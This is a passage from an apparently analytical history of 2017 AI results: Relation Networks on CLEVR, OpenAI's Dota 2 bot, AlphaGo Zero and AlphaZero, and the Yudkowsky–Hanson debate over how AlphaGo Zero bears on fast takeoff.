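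By 2019 several designs had scored 97 to 99 percent on CLEVR. FiLM reached 97.7 percent without any module for comparing pairs. Its question-reading network adjusts the filters that process the picture. This result weakens Santoro and colleagues' conclusion from Sort-of-CLEVR that networks without a dedicated relational component might be completely incapable of simple relational reasoning.

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) then examined what such high scores meant by keeping the pictures unchanged and recombining parts of the questions. CLEVR has questions that join two descriptions with "or" and questions about things that are the same size as something else, but no questions that do both. One of the seven CLOSURE tests does both, for example by asking how many things are either cubes or cylinders the same size as the red object. FiLM got 34 percent of these right and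 MAC 75 percent. On six of the seven tests, FiLM scored between 34 and 66 percent and MAC between 64 and 77 percent. Both did well on the seventh.

Further training that included just 36 examples of each new question type partly fixed the weakness. MAC rose from 75 to 91 percent on the "or" questions, but reached only 81 percent, up from 65, on one kind of comparison. CLOSURE did not test the Relation Network, so its results are evidence about high CLEVR scores in general. A system could answer almost every question from the generator without learning what "the same size as" means in a way that carried over to a new sentence.

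### Same or different

Sameness is perhaps the simplest relation between two shapes. It depends only on whether the shapes match, not on what they look like, as the machine-learning researcher Matthew Ricci explained to Quanta Magazine (2021). *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) found that convolutional networks learned spatial relations easily but had difficulty with sameness. The Relation Network had difficulty too, and tended to learn the particular shapes it had trained on. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018) contrasts this with newborn ducklings, which can learn the idea of sameness from a single example.

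Kim and colleagues also built a network that received each shape through a separate channel, and it learned the task easily. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in separating a picture into objects before comparing them. The Relation Network skips that step and compares the cells of a grid instead.

Puebla and Bowers ran the most informative test in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022). They trained several networks on pairs of black outlines and then tested them on nine new sets of pictures with different kinds of shapes. They scored each network by the probability that it would rate a random "same" picture as more likely to be "same" than a random "different" one, so 0.5 means guessing. The Relation Network scored above 0.9 on the original kind of picture and at least 0.8 on five of the new sets. It scored 0.7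 or less on arrows, on certain bent lines, and on outlines in random colours. The failure on coloured outlines matters most, because the network had done well on the same kind of irregular outline in black.

### Matrix puzzles

The harder test from DeepMind imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. The solver sees a three-by-three grid of small pictures with the last one missing, works out the rule that connects them, and picks the missing picture from eight candidates. Random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Barrett and colleagues trained networks on 1.2 million of these puzzles, and a version of the Relation Network did best, with 62.6 percent correct. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, got 42.0 percent. A ResNet that scored each candidate separately, as the Relation Network did, reached 48.0 percent, so part of the advantage came from that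 method.

The group then withheld certain kinds of puzzle from training:

| What was new in the test puzzles | Score of the Relation Network version |
|---|---|
| Nothing except the individual puzzles | 62.6% |
| Sizes or shades between familiar values | 64.4% |
| Familiar rules in new pairings | 41.9% |
| Sizes or shades beyond the familiar range | 17.2% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 12.5% |

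In the last case, the network had trained on rules about the colour of lines and the size of shapes, but never on the colour of shapes. It scored exactly what guessing would give. Barrett and colleagues remark that a person who could apply a rule to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to the colour of shapes.

CLEVR is thus a good example of a test whose scores show less than its name suggests. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it's named after. The 95.5 percent score measured accuracy on questions from one generator, but DeepMind and the press discussed it as progress in "relational reasoning", which ought to include reasoning about red cubes and coloured outlines.

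### Later designs and current models

The Relation Network was still a good idea. It was simple enough to write in one line, and it worked on several quite different problems. In one, ten balls moved around a table, some joined by invisible springs or rods. The network correctly identified all the connections in 93 percent of scenes, while an ordinary network of similar size did no better than chance. The Relation Network was also the best design overall in Puebla and Bowers's first experiment, despite its failures there.

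Comparing every pair of inputs proved useful well beyond such puzzles. The Transformer, published the same month, also relates every piece of its input to every other, although it weights the pieces differently and was not derived from the Relation Network. In a 2021 review of the field, Stabinger and colleagues expected some form of attention to be important for learning relations. It was therefore reasonable to see the pairwise design as significant, though the CLEVR score was a poor reason to do so.

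The pessimists also overreached. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the convolutional networks of the time could not learn same-different relations. But *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that both a ResNet and a Transformer for images could judge whether objects they had never seen were the same or different. Both networks had already trained on other images before training on the relation. The new objects were of the same general kind as the training objects, so this result doesn't fully answer the objection about arrows and colours. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) finds that even ordinary convolutional networks can learn the relation if they first train on many related tasks.

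CLEVR is now too easy to separate good systems from better ones, since a program-based system had reached 99.8 percent by 2018. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, still describes CLEVR and its swapped-colour version as tools for diagnosing visual reasoning. The scores above all come from networks trained specially for these puzzles, so they don't show how the general models of 2026 would do.

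## OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, August 2017: a live win with the details withheld

Readers could check PathNet and the Relation Network against a paper, but OpenAI introduced its Dota 2 bot with a live match and a short blog post. On 11 August 2017 the bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, in front of thousands of people at The International, the game's yearly tournament, in Seattle. OpenAI published some of the details five days later and others only the following summer. The bot played only a small part of the full game, and players soon found ways to beat it. But twenty months later, a larger system that OpenAI trained in much the same way beat the world champions, although most experts, including OpenAI's own, had thought that would take new ideas.

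### The match

In the full game of Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one of more than a hundred characters, called heroes, and earns gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base. A player who lands the killing blow on a creep, known as a last hit, collects gold. A game usually takes about 45 minutes.

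Dendi and the bot played one-on-one, both using Shadow Fiend, the only hero the bot could play. In this format, a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying one tower (Synced, 2018). The bot won the first game in under ten minutes. Dendi gave up the second and, according to GeekWire (2017), refused to play a third.

OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), says the bot played under "standard tournament rules". That was accurate for one-on-one Dota, which some tournaments include, and OpenAI named teams of five as its next step. But a reader who didn't know the game could easily think the bot had played the same format as everyone else at the tournament.

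OpenAI also called the bot "undefeated against many top professionals" that week, including SumaiL and Arteezy. The follow-up post, OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), records some losses. A professional called Pajkatt had beaten Monday's version in one game out of three. SumaiL lost all six games against Thursday's version but won at least one against Wednesday's. OpenAI was changing the bot almost daily, so "our bot" referred to several versions.

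### "Vastly more complex"

Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, tweeted that the game was "vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go", a claim Fortune reported in *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer* (Morris, 2017). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the audience that the bot was a step towards systems that could learn real-world tasks "like being a surgeon". On a hardware forum, the first person to reply in the thread *OpenAI Bot Remains Undefeated against World's Greatest Dota 2 Players* predicted that "we'll all become worthless".

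Musk was right about the full game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) compares the number of choices available at each step: about 35 in chess, about 250 in Go, and between 8,000 and 80,000 for OpenAI's later five-player Dota system. That system took about 20,000 steps in a game. Dota players also see only the parts of the map near their own team.

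Much of this complexity comes from choices that the Seattle match left out. By 2019 the game had 117 heroes, from which two teams of five can form about 22 quadrillion match-ups, and a plan that works against one set of heroes may fail against another. Dendi and the bot played only one match-up, Shadow Fiend against Shadow Fiend. Neither had to coordinate with teammates or give up something early for an advantage half an hour later. The Verge's *Did Elon Musk's AI champ destroy humans at video games* concludes that the restricted version was "probably not as complex as Go".

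The number of possible positions is a poor measure of a game's difficulty, because most of them differ in ways that don't matter, such as a hero standing slightly further to the left. The duel had hidden information and continuous movement, and therefore more possible positions than a Go board, but this doesn't show that it was harder. A commenter in the hardware forum's thread made a similar point, saying that Dota offers endless possibilities but only so many valid strategies. The commenter added that in the video Dendi often clicked to attack when he was out of range, while the bot had exact information about when it could hit.

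The bot read distances and health directly from the game's programming interface, whereas Dendi had to judge them from the screen. OpenAI (2018) reported that the bot had reacted in 67 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical human. Brockman told The Verge that the bot could have learned to read the screen too, but that this would have added nothing to the research. That is a fair defence of the design, but the match's restrictions still removed most of the long-term planning, which researchers considered the hard part of Dota, and made timing and precision count for much more.

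### Reading with the details missing

Some viewers doubted that the contest was sound science, a question Fuzyll (2017) raised in *Fairness in Man vs. Machine Competitions*. Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, tried to work out what the bot probably was. The day after the match, he published *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, in which he called the result awesome but answered "maybe" when considering whether it was a step forward for machine learning.

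His reason was that a program can beat people at a game while learning very little. One bot had completed Pokémon Red in record time by following a human-designed flowchart. AlphaGo was impressive because it combined several methods in a new way. A viewer who sees only the victory can't tell which kind of program has won.

Irpan therefore proposed a rule for demonstrations and papers: "if something isn't mentioned or shown, it isn't proven to work yet". OpenAI had shown only Shadow Fiend duels, so he assumed, correctly, that the bot could play nothing else. He compared the bot to one for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee that could beat professionals, but only if both players chose Captain Falcon and fought on one particular stage. He didn't hold the limits against OpenAI, since it makes sense to try an easy version of a problem first.

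He then listed what he would need to know, and guessed at most of the answers.

| Irpan's question | His guess | What OpenAI later disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| What information does the bot get? | Exact positions and health from the game's interface, not screen images | Data from the interface (16 August) |
| What actions can it take? | Map coordinates, ability keys and direct targeting of units | Moving to a location, attacking a unit, using an item (16 August) |
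| How often does it act? | No guess | About as often as a person (16 August) |
| What earns a reward? | Winning, plus partial credit for experience, gold or health | Winning, plus measures such as health and last hits (16 August) |
| Which learning algorithm? | Probably Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an existing method | PPO, in a smaller version of the 2018 system (June 2018) |
| How much training? | "A while", since two weeks means little without the number of machines | 8 petaflop/s-days (August 2018) |

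A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a quadrillion operations per second for a whole day.

Irpan was most interested in the question about rewards. A program rewarded only for winning gets little information about which of its thousands of actions helped. Designers can make learning easier through reward shaping, which means giving small rewards during the game for things they expect to be useful, such as last hits. But this also puts the designers' own knowledge of the game into the system, which matters when judging the result. Irpan thought a bot that had learned from wins and losses alone would be even more impressive, and only barely possible.

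OpenAI later trained a one-on-one bot that received rewards only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly but still reached the level of a semi-professional. Shaping thus sped up learning a great deal, and perhaps helped the bot reach the level of the top professionals, but the bot could have become very good without it.

### What the bot learned and what people supplied

OpenAI announced that the bot had learned "from scratch by self-play", which was true of most of its tactics. It learned to feint by starting an attack and then cancelling it, so that the opponent dodged an attack that never came. It also learned to cast spells while out of the opponent's sight, which stops the opponent's magic wand, a healing item, from gaining charges. OpenAI's team didn't know about this rule until SumaiL pointed out what the bot was doing.

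The strangest tactic the bot learned was to look weak and lure its opponent into attacking. This appeared on the Wednesday of the tournament, three hours before a match with Arteezy. The newest version took a lot of needless damage at the start, and the team's semi-professional tester declared it broken. He ran in to kill it and lost five times in a row.

People supplied other parts of the bot's play. OpenAI's engineers wrote a few dozen sets of items that the bot could buy, and chose one for the matches. They also separately trained the creep block, an opening manoeuvre in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. In Y Combinator's interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (November 2017), Brockman recalled training a network to imitate the creep blocking in recorded human games. A colleague then improved the network with reinforcement learning. Brockman didn't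 say whether that version played against Dendi. If it did, OpenAI was wrong to announce that the bot "does not use imitation learning".

The engineers didn't trust the baiting version, so during the tournament they joined two bots by hand: Monday's, which handled the first wave of creeps well, and the newer one, which was better at everything afterwards. They finished twenty minutes before Arteezy arrived, and he lost to the combined bot. Further self-play removed the problem, as the bot learned not to fall for its own bait. Szymon Sidor, a researcher on the team, estimated in the same interview that the machine-learning science had taken perhaps a few person-weeks and that the rest was engineering.

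### How players beat it

After the show, visitors could play the bot themselves. Valve, the game's publisher, offered a prize to the first 50 who beat it, and htxt.co.za (2017) reported that all 50 were gone by the end of the night. OpenAI counted more than 1,000 games and found that players had won in three main ways:

- They lured the bot's creeps into chasing them, again and again, until dozens were following them around the map and the bot's undefended tower fell.
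- They bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, and used the speed for an early kill.
- They landed three to five of Shadow Fiend's spells in quick succession before the bot had gained a level, which took great skill.

The creep trick reveals the most about the bot. In self-play, a program faces only opponents like itself, and no version of the bot had ever run in circles with a crowd of creeps behind it. A human player would soon have understood what was happening. Pajkatt had won on Monday for a similar reason. He bought a magic wand earlier than any opponent the bot had faced, saved up its healing, and survived a fight the bot had predicted it would win.

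OpenAI fixed that weakness by adding the early wand to the list of items used in training. Brockman told The Verge that once the bot had learned such strategies, it wouldn't fall for them again. But it learned them between matches, after engineers had adjusted its training, while its opponents could change their approach during a game.

PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* goes too far, though, in reporting that players who had studied the bot could beat it "fairly handily". Fifty wins in 1,000 games would be 5 percent, and though the real number may have been higher, most challengers clearly lost. By November, the best record Brockman and Sidor could recall was that of a professional who, after hundreds of games, was winning 20 to 30 percent of the time. Sidor said this player hadn't found a trick but had become about as good as the bot at its own style. The team's tester also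 learned a strategy from the bot and surprised Arteezy with it. The bot's tactics were therefore sound against normal play, and it failed mainly when opponents did something unusual.

### OpenAI Five

In August 2017 OpenAI planned to begin work on the full game by imitating human players, and it had collected 5.8 million recorded games to do so. It turned out not to need the recordings, because OpenAI Five, its team of five bots, learned by self-play with the same algorithm on a larger scale. Each hero had its own copy of the network, with no communication channel between the copies.

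| Version | Training (petaflop/s-days) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-on-one bot, August 2017 | 8 | Beat Dendi 2–0 |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 | 11 | Beat amateur teams |
| OpenAI Five, 5 August 2018 | 35 | Beat a team of mostly former professionals 2–1 |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | about 770 | Beat OG, the world champions, 2–0 |

The June version played with important parts of the game switched off. The August version lost one game, in which the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Before that game began, the system's estimated chance of winning was 2.9 percent (OpenAI, 2018).

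Later that August, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and the other to a group of Chinese stars. OpenAI had just dropped a rule that gave every hero an invulnerable courier to deliver healing items, which had let the bots attack almost without pause. The bots had trained with the normal single courier for only six days, but OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) did not attribute the losses to this change. Both human teams took time during the games to trap the bots in situations they didn't know how to escape, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018), so unfamiliar situations were still a weakness a year after the creep trick.

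The version that beat the champions, OG, had trained for ten months and played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota. Some of that training went into adapting to repeated changes in the game and the software. When the researchers trained a new system with the final settings from the start, it needed only about 150 petaflop/s-days and won 98 percent of its games against the version that beat OG.

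Even then, OpenAI Five wasn't playing the whole game. It could use 17 of the 117 heroes, which allows about 5 million match-ups instead of 22 quadrillion. OpenAI had removed some items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written code still controlled item purchases and the courier. OpenAI had tried expanding to 25 heroes. After several weeks, the bots played the added heroes better than about 95 percent of human players do, but they weren't improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match.

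OpenAI then let anyone play the system for four days. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it still won 99.0 percent of the rest. OpenAI Five was much harder to exploit than the one-on-one bot, which had lost at least 50 games on its first night. We don't know how it would have done against professionals with hundreds of games of practice, because OpenAI retired it.

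### Whether the match predicted the later win

The enthusiasts of 2017 were right that AI would soon win at Dota, and Irpan was wrong that current approaches couldn't solve the full game and that researchers needed new ideas. OpenAI had chosen Dota because the game seemed out of reach of existing methods, and OpenAI (2019) admitted to being surprised that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". After OpenAI's first wins over amateurs, Irpan (2018) wrote that he hadn't expected plain PPO to work in such long games, and that he now gave hardware 60 percent of the credit for AI progress instead of 50.

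The match was still weak evidence for what followed, since a duel of under ten minutes couldn't show whether the method would handle 45 minutes of teamwork. OpenAI had better evidence in its training records. A chart in the 16 August post shows the bot's skill rating rising in nearly a straight line, and OpenAI credited the rise partly to "scaling things up". Jonathan Raiman, a member of the team, told Synced that the one-on-one results had led his colleagues to think the same algorithm might manage the full game with enough computers.

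Outsiders couldn't easily reach that conclusion, because OpenAI was withholding the name of the algorithm and the amount of computation. Irpan suspected that the algorithm was off-the-shelf and took this as a sign that the bot contained few breakthroughs. He was right that it contained few, but this was also a reason to expect more from it. If an ordinary method had beaten professionals with 8 petaflop/s-days of training, OpenAI could try the same method with a hundred times as much computation, without needing a new idea.

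Brockman was too optimistic about the date. He told The Verge that OpenAI was aiming to win at five against five by the next year's tournament, but it took eight months longer and won with only a small selection of heroes. His comparison with surgery has less support. OpenAI did use the same training system to train a program entirely in simulation to turn a block with a robotic hand, and the program then worked on a physical hand. Brockman pointed to such work in Fortune's (2019) coverage of the win over OG. But Berner and colleagues suggest only that their methods would work for two-sided contests that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once, and a program can't get 45,000 years of practice at surgery that way.

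## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, October to December 2017: learning without human games

Two months after the Dota 2 match in Seattle, DeepMind published a Go program that had learned from self-play alone, whereas engineers had supplied parts of the Dota 2 bot's play by hand. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. In December a more general version, AlphaZero, beat leading programs at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The method is still used, but it relied on unlimited practice with a clear result at the end of every game, which few problems other than board games offer. Researchers later found that Go programs trained this way could lose to opponents that human amateurs can beat.

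### How the training loop works

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Nobody can check every continuation, so a program has to pick out promising moves and judge unfinished positions. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each job and learned first from expert games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two with a single network:

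(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position on the board, p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training went as follows:

1. The network starts with random weights, so its first suggestions are worthless.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 1,600 simulations in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method of exploring possible continuations. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position.
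3. To decide which moves are promising, the search adds two numbers. Q is the average evaluation of the positions it has found after a move. U is a bonus that grows with the probability the network gives the move and shrinks each time the search tries it.
4. The program counts how often the search tried each move, turns the counts into probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move.
5. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
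6. Training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then plays the next games.

Step 6 amounts to reducing a single number, the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, and the second penalises disagreement with the search. The third keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The search tries A 400 times, B 1,100 times and C 100 times, because the positions after B keep getting high evaluations. π is then about 25, 69 and 6 percent. Training shifts the network towards B, so in similar positions the next search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

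The loop works only if the search chooses better moves than the network does alone, and it did. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games, the finished program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

Search probably also explains why training was so stable, which gwern had asked the team about on Reddit. Programs that learn by self-play can go round in circles, like a rock-paper-scissors player who only learns to beat the previous choice. In Silver's question session, Thomas Anthony, the researcher with nearly the same algorithm, suggested that a program without search learns to steer towards positions that its copy plays badly, and only later learns to play them better. Looking ahead lets the program find the better reply before the network has learned to aim for those positions. His group's program stayed stable even when they threw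 away all the old training games after every round.

### What made AlphaGo Zero stronger

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted three days and 4.9 million games, and the resulting program won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol, under the time limits of that match. The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. That program won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, the undefeated version from January.

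| Program | Learned from human games? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 5,185 |

The biggest jump is in the second-to-last row, although most readers concentrated on the last. Master had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used hand-designed features. It was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was 327 points above Master. So about three quarters of the improvement since the Lee Sedol match came while the program still used human knowledge.

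An ablation supports the same conclusion. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games. Replacing the older design with a residual network, whose shortcuts between layers make deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more.

DeepMind also tested the value of human data by training an identical network to predict expert moves. It predicted 60.4 percent correctly, a record at the time. The self-taught program was worse at predicting human moves but beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. Human games were therefore unnecessary and eventually a handicap, though better network design strengthened the program more than dropping human games did.

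This surprised people who followed the field. In *Alpha Go Zero comments*, a LessWrong post from the day after the announcement, Kyre (2017) recalled guessing that learning from scratch would take between three months and several years. After reading the paper, Kyre estimated that human games would have saved Master perhaps a day.

### AlphaZero: one algorithm, three networks

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed the parts of the method that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry, which chess lacks because pawns move in only one direction. It also predicted an expected result instead of a win or loss, since chess games often end in draws. AlphaGo Zero had let a new network produce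 training games only if it won more than 55 percent of a test match against the previous best, whereas AlphaZero kept updating one network. The settings were the same for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of random exploration, which depended on the usual number of legal moves.

| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Training time | Self-play games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 | 9 hours | 44 million |
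| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 | 12 hours | 24 million |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 60 | – | 40 | 34 hours | 21 million |

The chess result was the most informative about generality. Stockfish contained decades of human work, including hand-designed measures of king safety and pawn structure, a special search for positions with captures pending, and many rules for deciding which lines to ignore. AlphaZero had none of this. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and relied on its network to choose the most promising ones.

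In October, LessWrong members disagreed about whether the method would work on chess, in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay on AlphaGo Zero. Zvi predicted that it should work with almost no changes and said it wouldn't be shocking if it crushed the best programs. gjm expected a fast conventional program to search too deeply for it to compete, and mentioned Giraffe, an earlier neural-network chess program that was much weaker than its rivals. Zvi was right. Matthew Lai, who wrote Giraffe, had since joined DeepMind and worked on both papers.

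AlphaZero was a general method for producing narrow systems. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, and, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, one trained on shogi can't play Go well. The Go result was also more modest than it looked, because AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, not the much stronger one trained for 40 days.

### Four chips to play, thousands to train

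Both programs played their matches on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks. Yudkowsky opened his essay with this figure, which is easy to mistake for the number used in training. To train AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network. Nine hours of chess training therefore took 45,000 chip-hours of self-play, or about five years on one chip.

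We can estimate the scale of AlphaGo Zero's training similarly. Each move took about 0.4 seconds and a game of Go lasts roughly 200 moves, so its 4.9 million games come to more than twelve years of continuous play. Finishing them in three days would take about 1,500 machines playing at once.

DeepMind's announcement encouraged the confusion with a chart showing power consumption falling as the hardware went from 176 graphics processors for AlphaGo Fan to four TPUs for AlphaGo Zero. The chart covered only the hardware used for playing. In the MetaFilter thread *I, for one, welcome our new robot Go masters*, lastobelus called the efficiency gain "the real story" and expected it to continue. Coventry replied that much of the gain came from a one-time switch to purpose-built chips. But Coventry also thought that about $100,000 of hardware would be enough to reproduce the paper, which works out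 to less than $70 per machine for 1,500 machines.

### What DeepMind supplied

DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That was fair as a description of Go strategy, but the program did receive several things:

- **The exact rules.** The search used them to work out which moves were legal and what position each would lead to.
- **Perfect information.** Both players see the whole board, so the program never had to guess what its opponent was hiding.
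- **A clear winner.** The rules settle every finished game, so nobody had to judge whether the program had done well.
- **A free simulator.** A computer can play millions of games, and losing one does no harm.
- **A suitable network.** It reads the board as a grid, and researchers had developed its design for recognising images.

Silver and colleagues were open about most of this and listed the knowledge that someone would have to replace to apply the method to another game. The list is short, but for many real problems the equivalent knowledge would be very hard to supply. One person in the Reddit session asked how to train a driverless car this way when the program would need millions of crashes to learn from. Silver answered only a question about Go in the same comment.

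In the best plain explanation of the method, a MetaFilter member called panic compared the network to a creature's eye and the search to its brain, and concluded that the method would work for any game with turns and a measurable outcome. Coventry objected that games that depend on human conversation, such as Diplomacy, would have to wait for better language understanding. This was a good forecast, since Meta's Cicero, which reached a high standard at Diplomacy in 2022, combined a language model with planning and self-play.

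DeepMind proposed protein folding as a next application, and some readers were more excited by this than by Go. One commenter on Kyre's post thought that a solution would lead to powerful nanotechnology. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most proteins accurately, but unlike AlphaGo Zero, it learned from human data, namely structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

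### Go players and sceptics

Go players mostly wanted to use the program. In Silver's session they asked for its evaluation of a famous move from 1846, its solution to a problem that has defeated professionals, and its source code. Silver answered that AlphaGo had been retired and that its code was "prohibitively intricate" to release. One player said the earlier self-play games DeepMind released had shocked professionals, with moves that looked almost alien.

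Several people asked how large a handicap the program could give a top professional. Silver said Master could give AlphaGo Lee three free stones and still win, and AlphaGo Lee could do the same against AlphaGo Fan. He warned against applying this to humans, because a program that learns by self-play is especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. The same caution applies to the 100–0 score and the Elo ratings, because both came from matches between programs, several of them closely related.

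AlphaGo Zero also learned Go in a different order from humans. Beginners learn the ladder, a simple chase across the board, in their first lessons. The program learned it only late in training, when its play was already sophisticated in other ways.

On MetaFilter, one member wrote that "if you can computerize Go, we have artificial intelligence and all that means". Others were suspicious because peer reviewers couldn't have rerun the experiment. The member Devonian compared the publicity to IBM's promotion of Watson, a question-answering system that had delivered much less than promised, and advised readers to be more sceptical the fewer details a company gives. That's a good rule, but it suits the Dota match better than AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero's method so completely that outsiders soon rebuilt it.

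### Complaints about the chess and shogi matches

Chess programmers also objected to the match conditions. Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which is little for the 64 processor threads it ran on. Each side had one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. DeepMind used the official release of Stockfish 8 rather than a newer development version. In shogi, DeepMind switched off a rule that lets a player claim victory by bringing the king safely to the far side of the board.

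On LessWrong, gjm objected, more fundamentally, that the hardware was unequal. By gjm's rough calculation, AlphaZero had 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish. If each doubling of speed were worth 20 Elo points, Stockfish with that much power would score about 80 percent against the ordinary version. AlphaZero had scored only 64 percent, counting draws as half. So the evidence was still just about consistent with the idea that chess programs play best without a neural network.

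The calculation depends on a guess about doublings, and no computer existed on which Stockfish could have used that power. In 2018 DeepMind answered the complaints about settings by publishing a 1,000-game match under normal tournament time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. In 2020 Stockfish's developers disproved the idea about neural networks by adding a small one to the program (*ChessQA*, 2025, cites their announcement). They kept the fast conventional search, so gjm had been right to value it.

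### Yudkowsky and Hanson on fast takeoff

The most ambitious interpretation of AlphaGo Zero concerned "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a fast takeoff, in which one AI system quickly goes from modest ability to far beyond the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated this on a blog in 2008, and the exchange became a book in 2013. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve itself would gain abilities very quickly. Hanson expected progress to come from many firms accumulating specialised knowledge and sharing their tools, so that none would get far ahead.

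Yudkowsky, who had argued a week earlier that no single event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI, claimed that AlphaGo Zero supported his side against Hanson's. He granted that it wasn't a general AI. But he argued that on Hanson's view, human knowledge and a market of specialised components should prevent rapid gains, whereas a single laboratory had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and built a better player. In two years, programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far better than all of them, even without improving themselves. He added that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

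His claim about design holds up well. In the ablation, two changes to the network were worth about 1,200 Elo points, and AlphaZero then succeeded at chess as AlphaGo Zero had at Go. His claim about human knowledge is weaker, since Master had made most of the gain while still using human knowledge. The researchers' own knowledge mattered too. Schrittwieser said on Reddit that AlphaGo Zero combined lessons from all the earlier versions.

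DeepMind's lead was also too short to support his argument. The company took its network design from image recognition and its search from earlier Go programs, and Anthony's group had independently developed nearly the same algorithm. By 2019 outsiders had built Leela Zero, KataGo and ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. KataGo overtook the other two after training that would have taken one graphics processor 513 days, a tiny fraction of the computation DeepMind used. DeepMind had a real advantage, but ideas and tools spread much as Hanson would expect.

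AlphaGo Zero needed only three days partly because so many machines were working at once. One LessWrong commenter calculated that it had learned from a million times fewer games than humanity had played. Two others replied that people also learn Go by solving problems and discussing games. By the first commenter's own figures, a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime, so AlphaGo Zero needed more than a hundred lifetimes of play. The result shows that a program can pass through the human range of ability quickly, which is part of Yudkowsky's case, but it has little to do with an AI that improves its own design, because AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm stayed the same throughout.

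Hanson replied within days that computer science already had many simple general tools, such as sorting and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more and doubted it was the last one needed. In his view, a system that could do most of the mental work in an economy would have to combine many tools in complicated ways, and in such systems the details matter more than the overall design. He also observed that most innovations are small, but a single one can sometimes make a big difference to one product, such as a Go program. A nation grows much more steadily because it combines the work of a great many teams.

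This last point is the best in his reply, because it means that a sudden gain at Go is consistent with his theory. But his comparison with sorting understates the result. Sorting is one component that programmers build into larger systems, whereas AlphaZero replaced whole systems, including Stockfish's long list of hand-made parts. Before AlphaZero existed, one commenter made this objection about Go, arguing that earlier programs had captured the structure of a game through a complicated combination of tools and that the new tool had removed the need for the combination.

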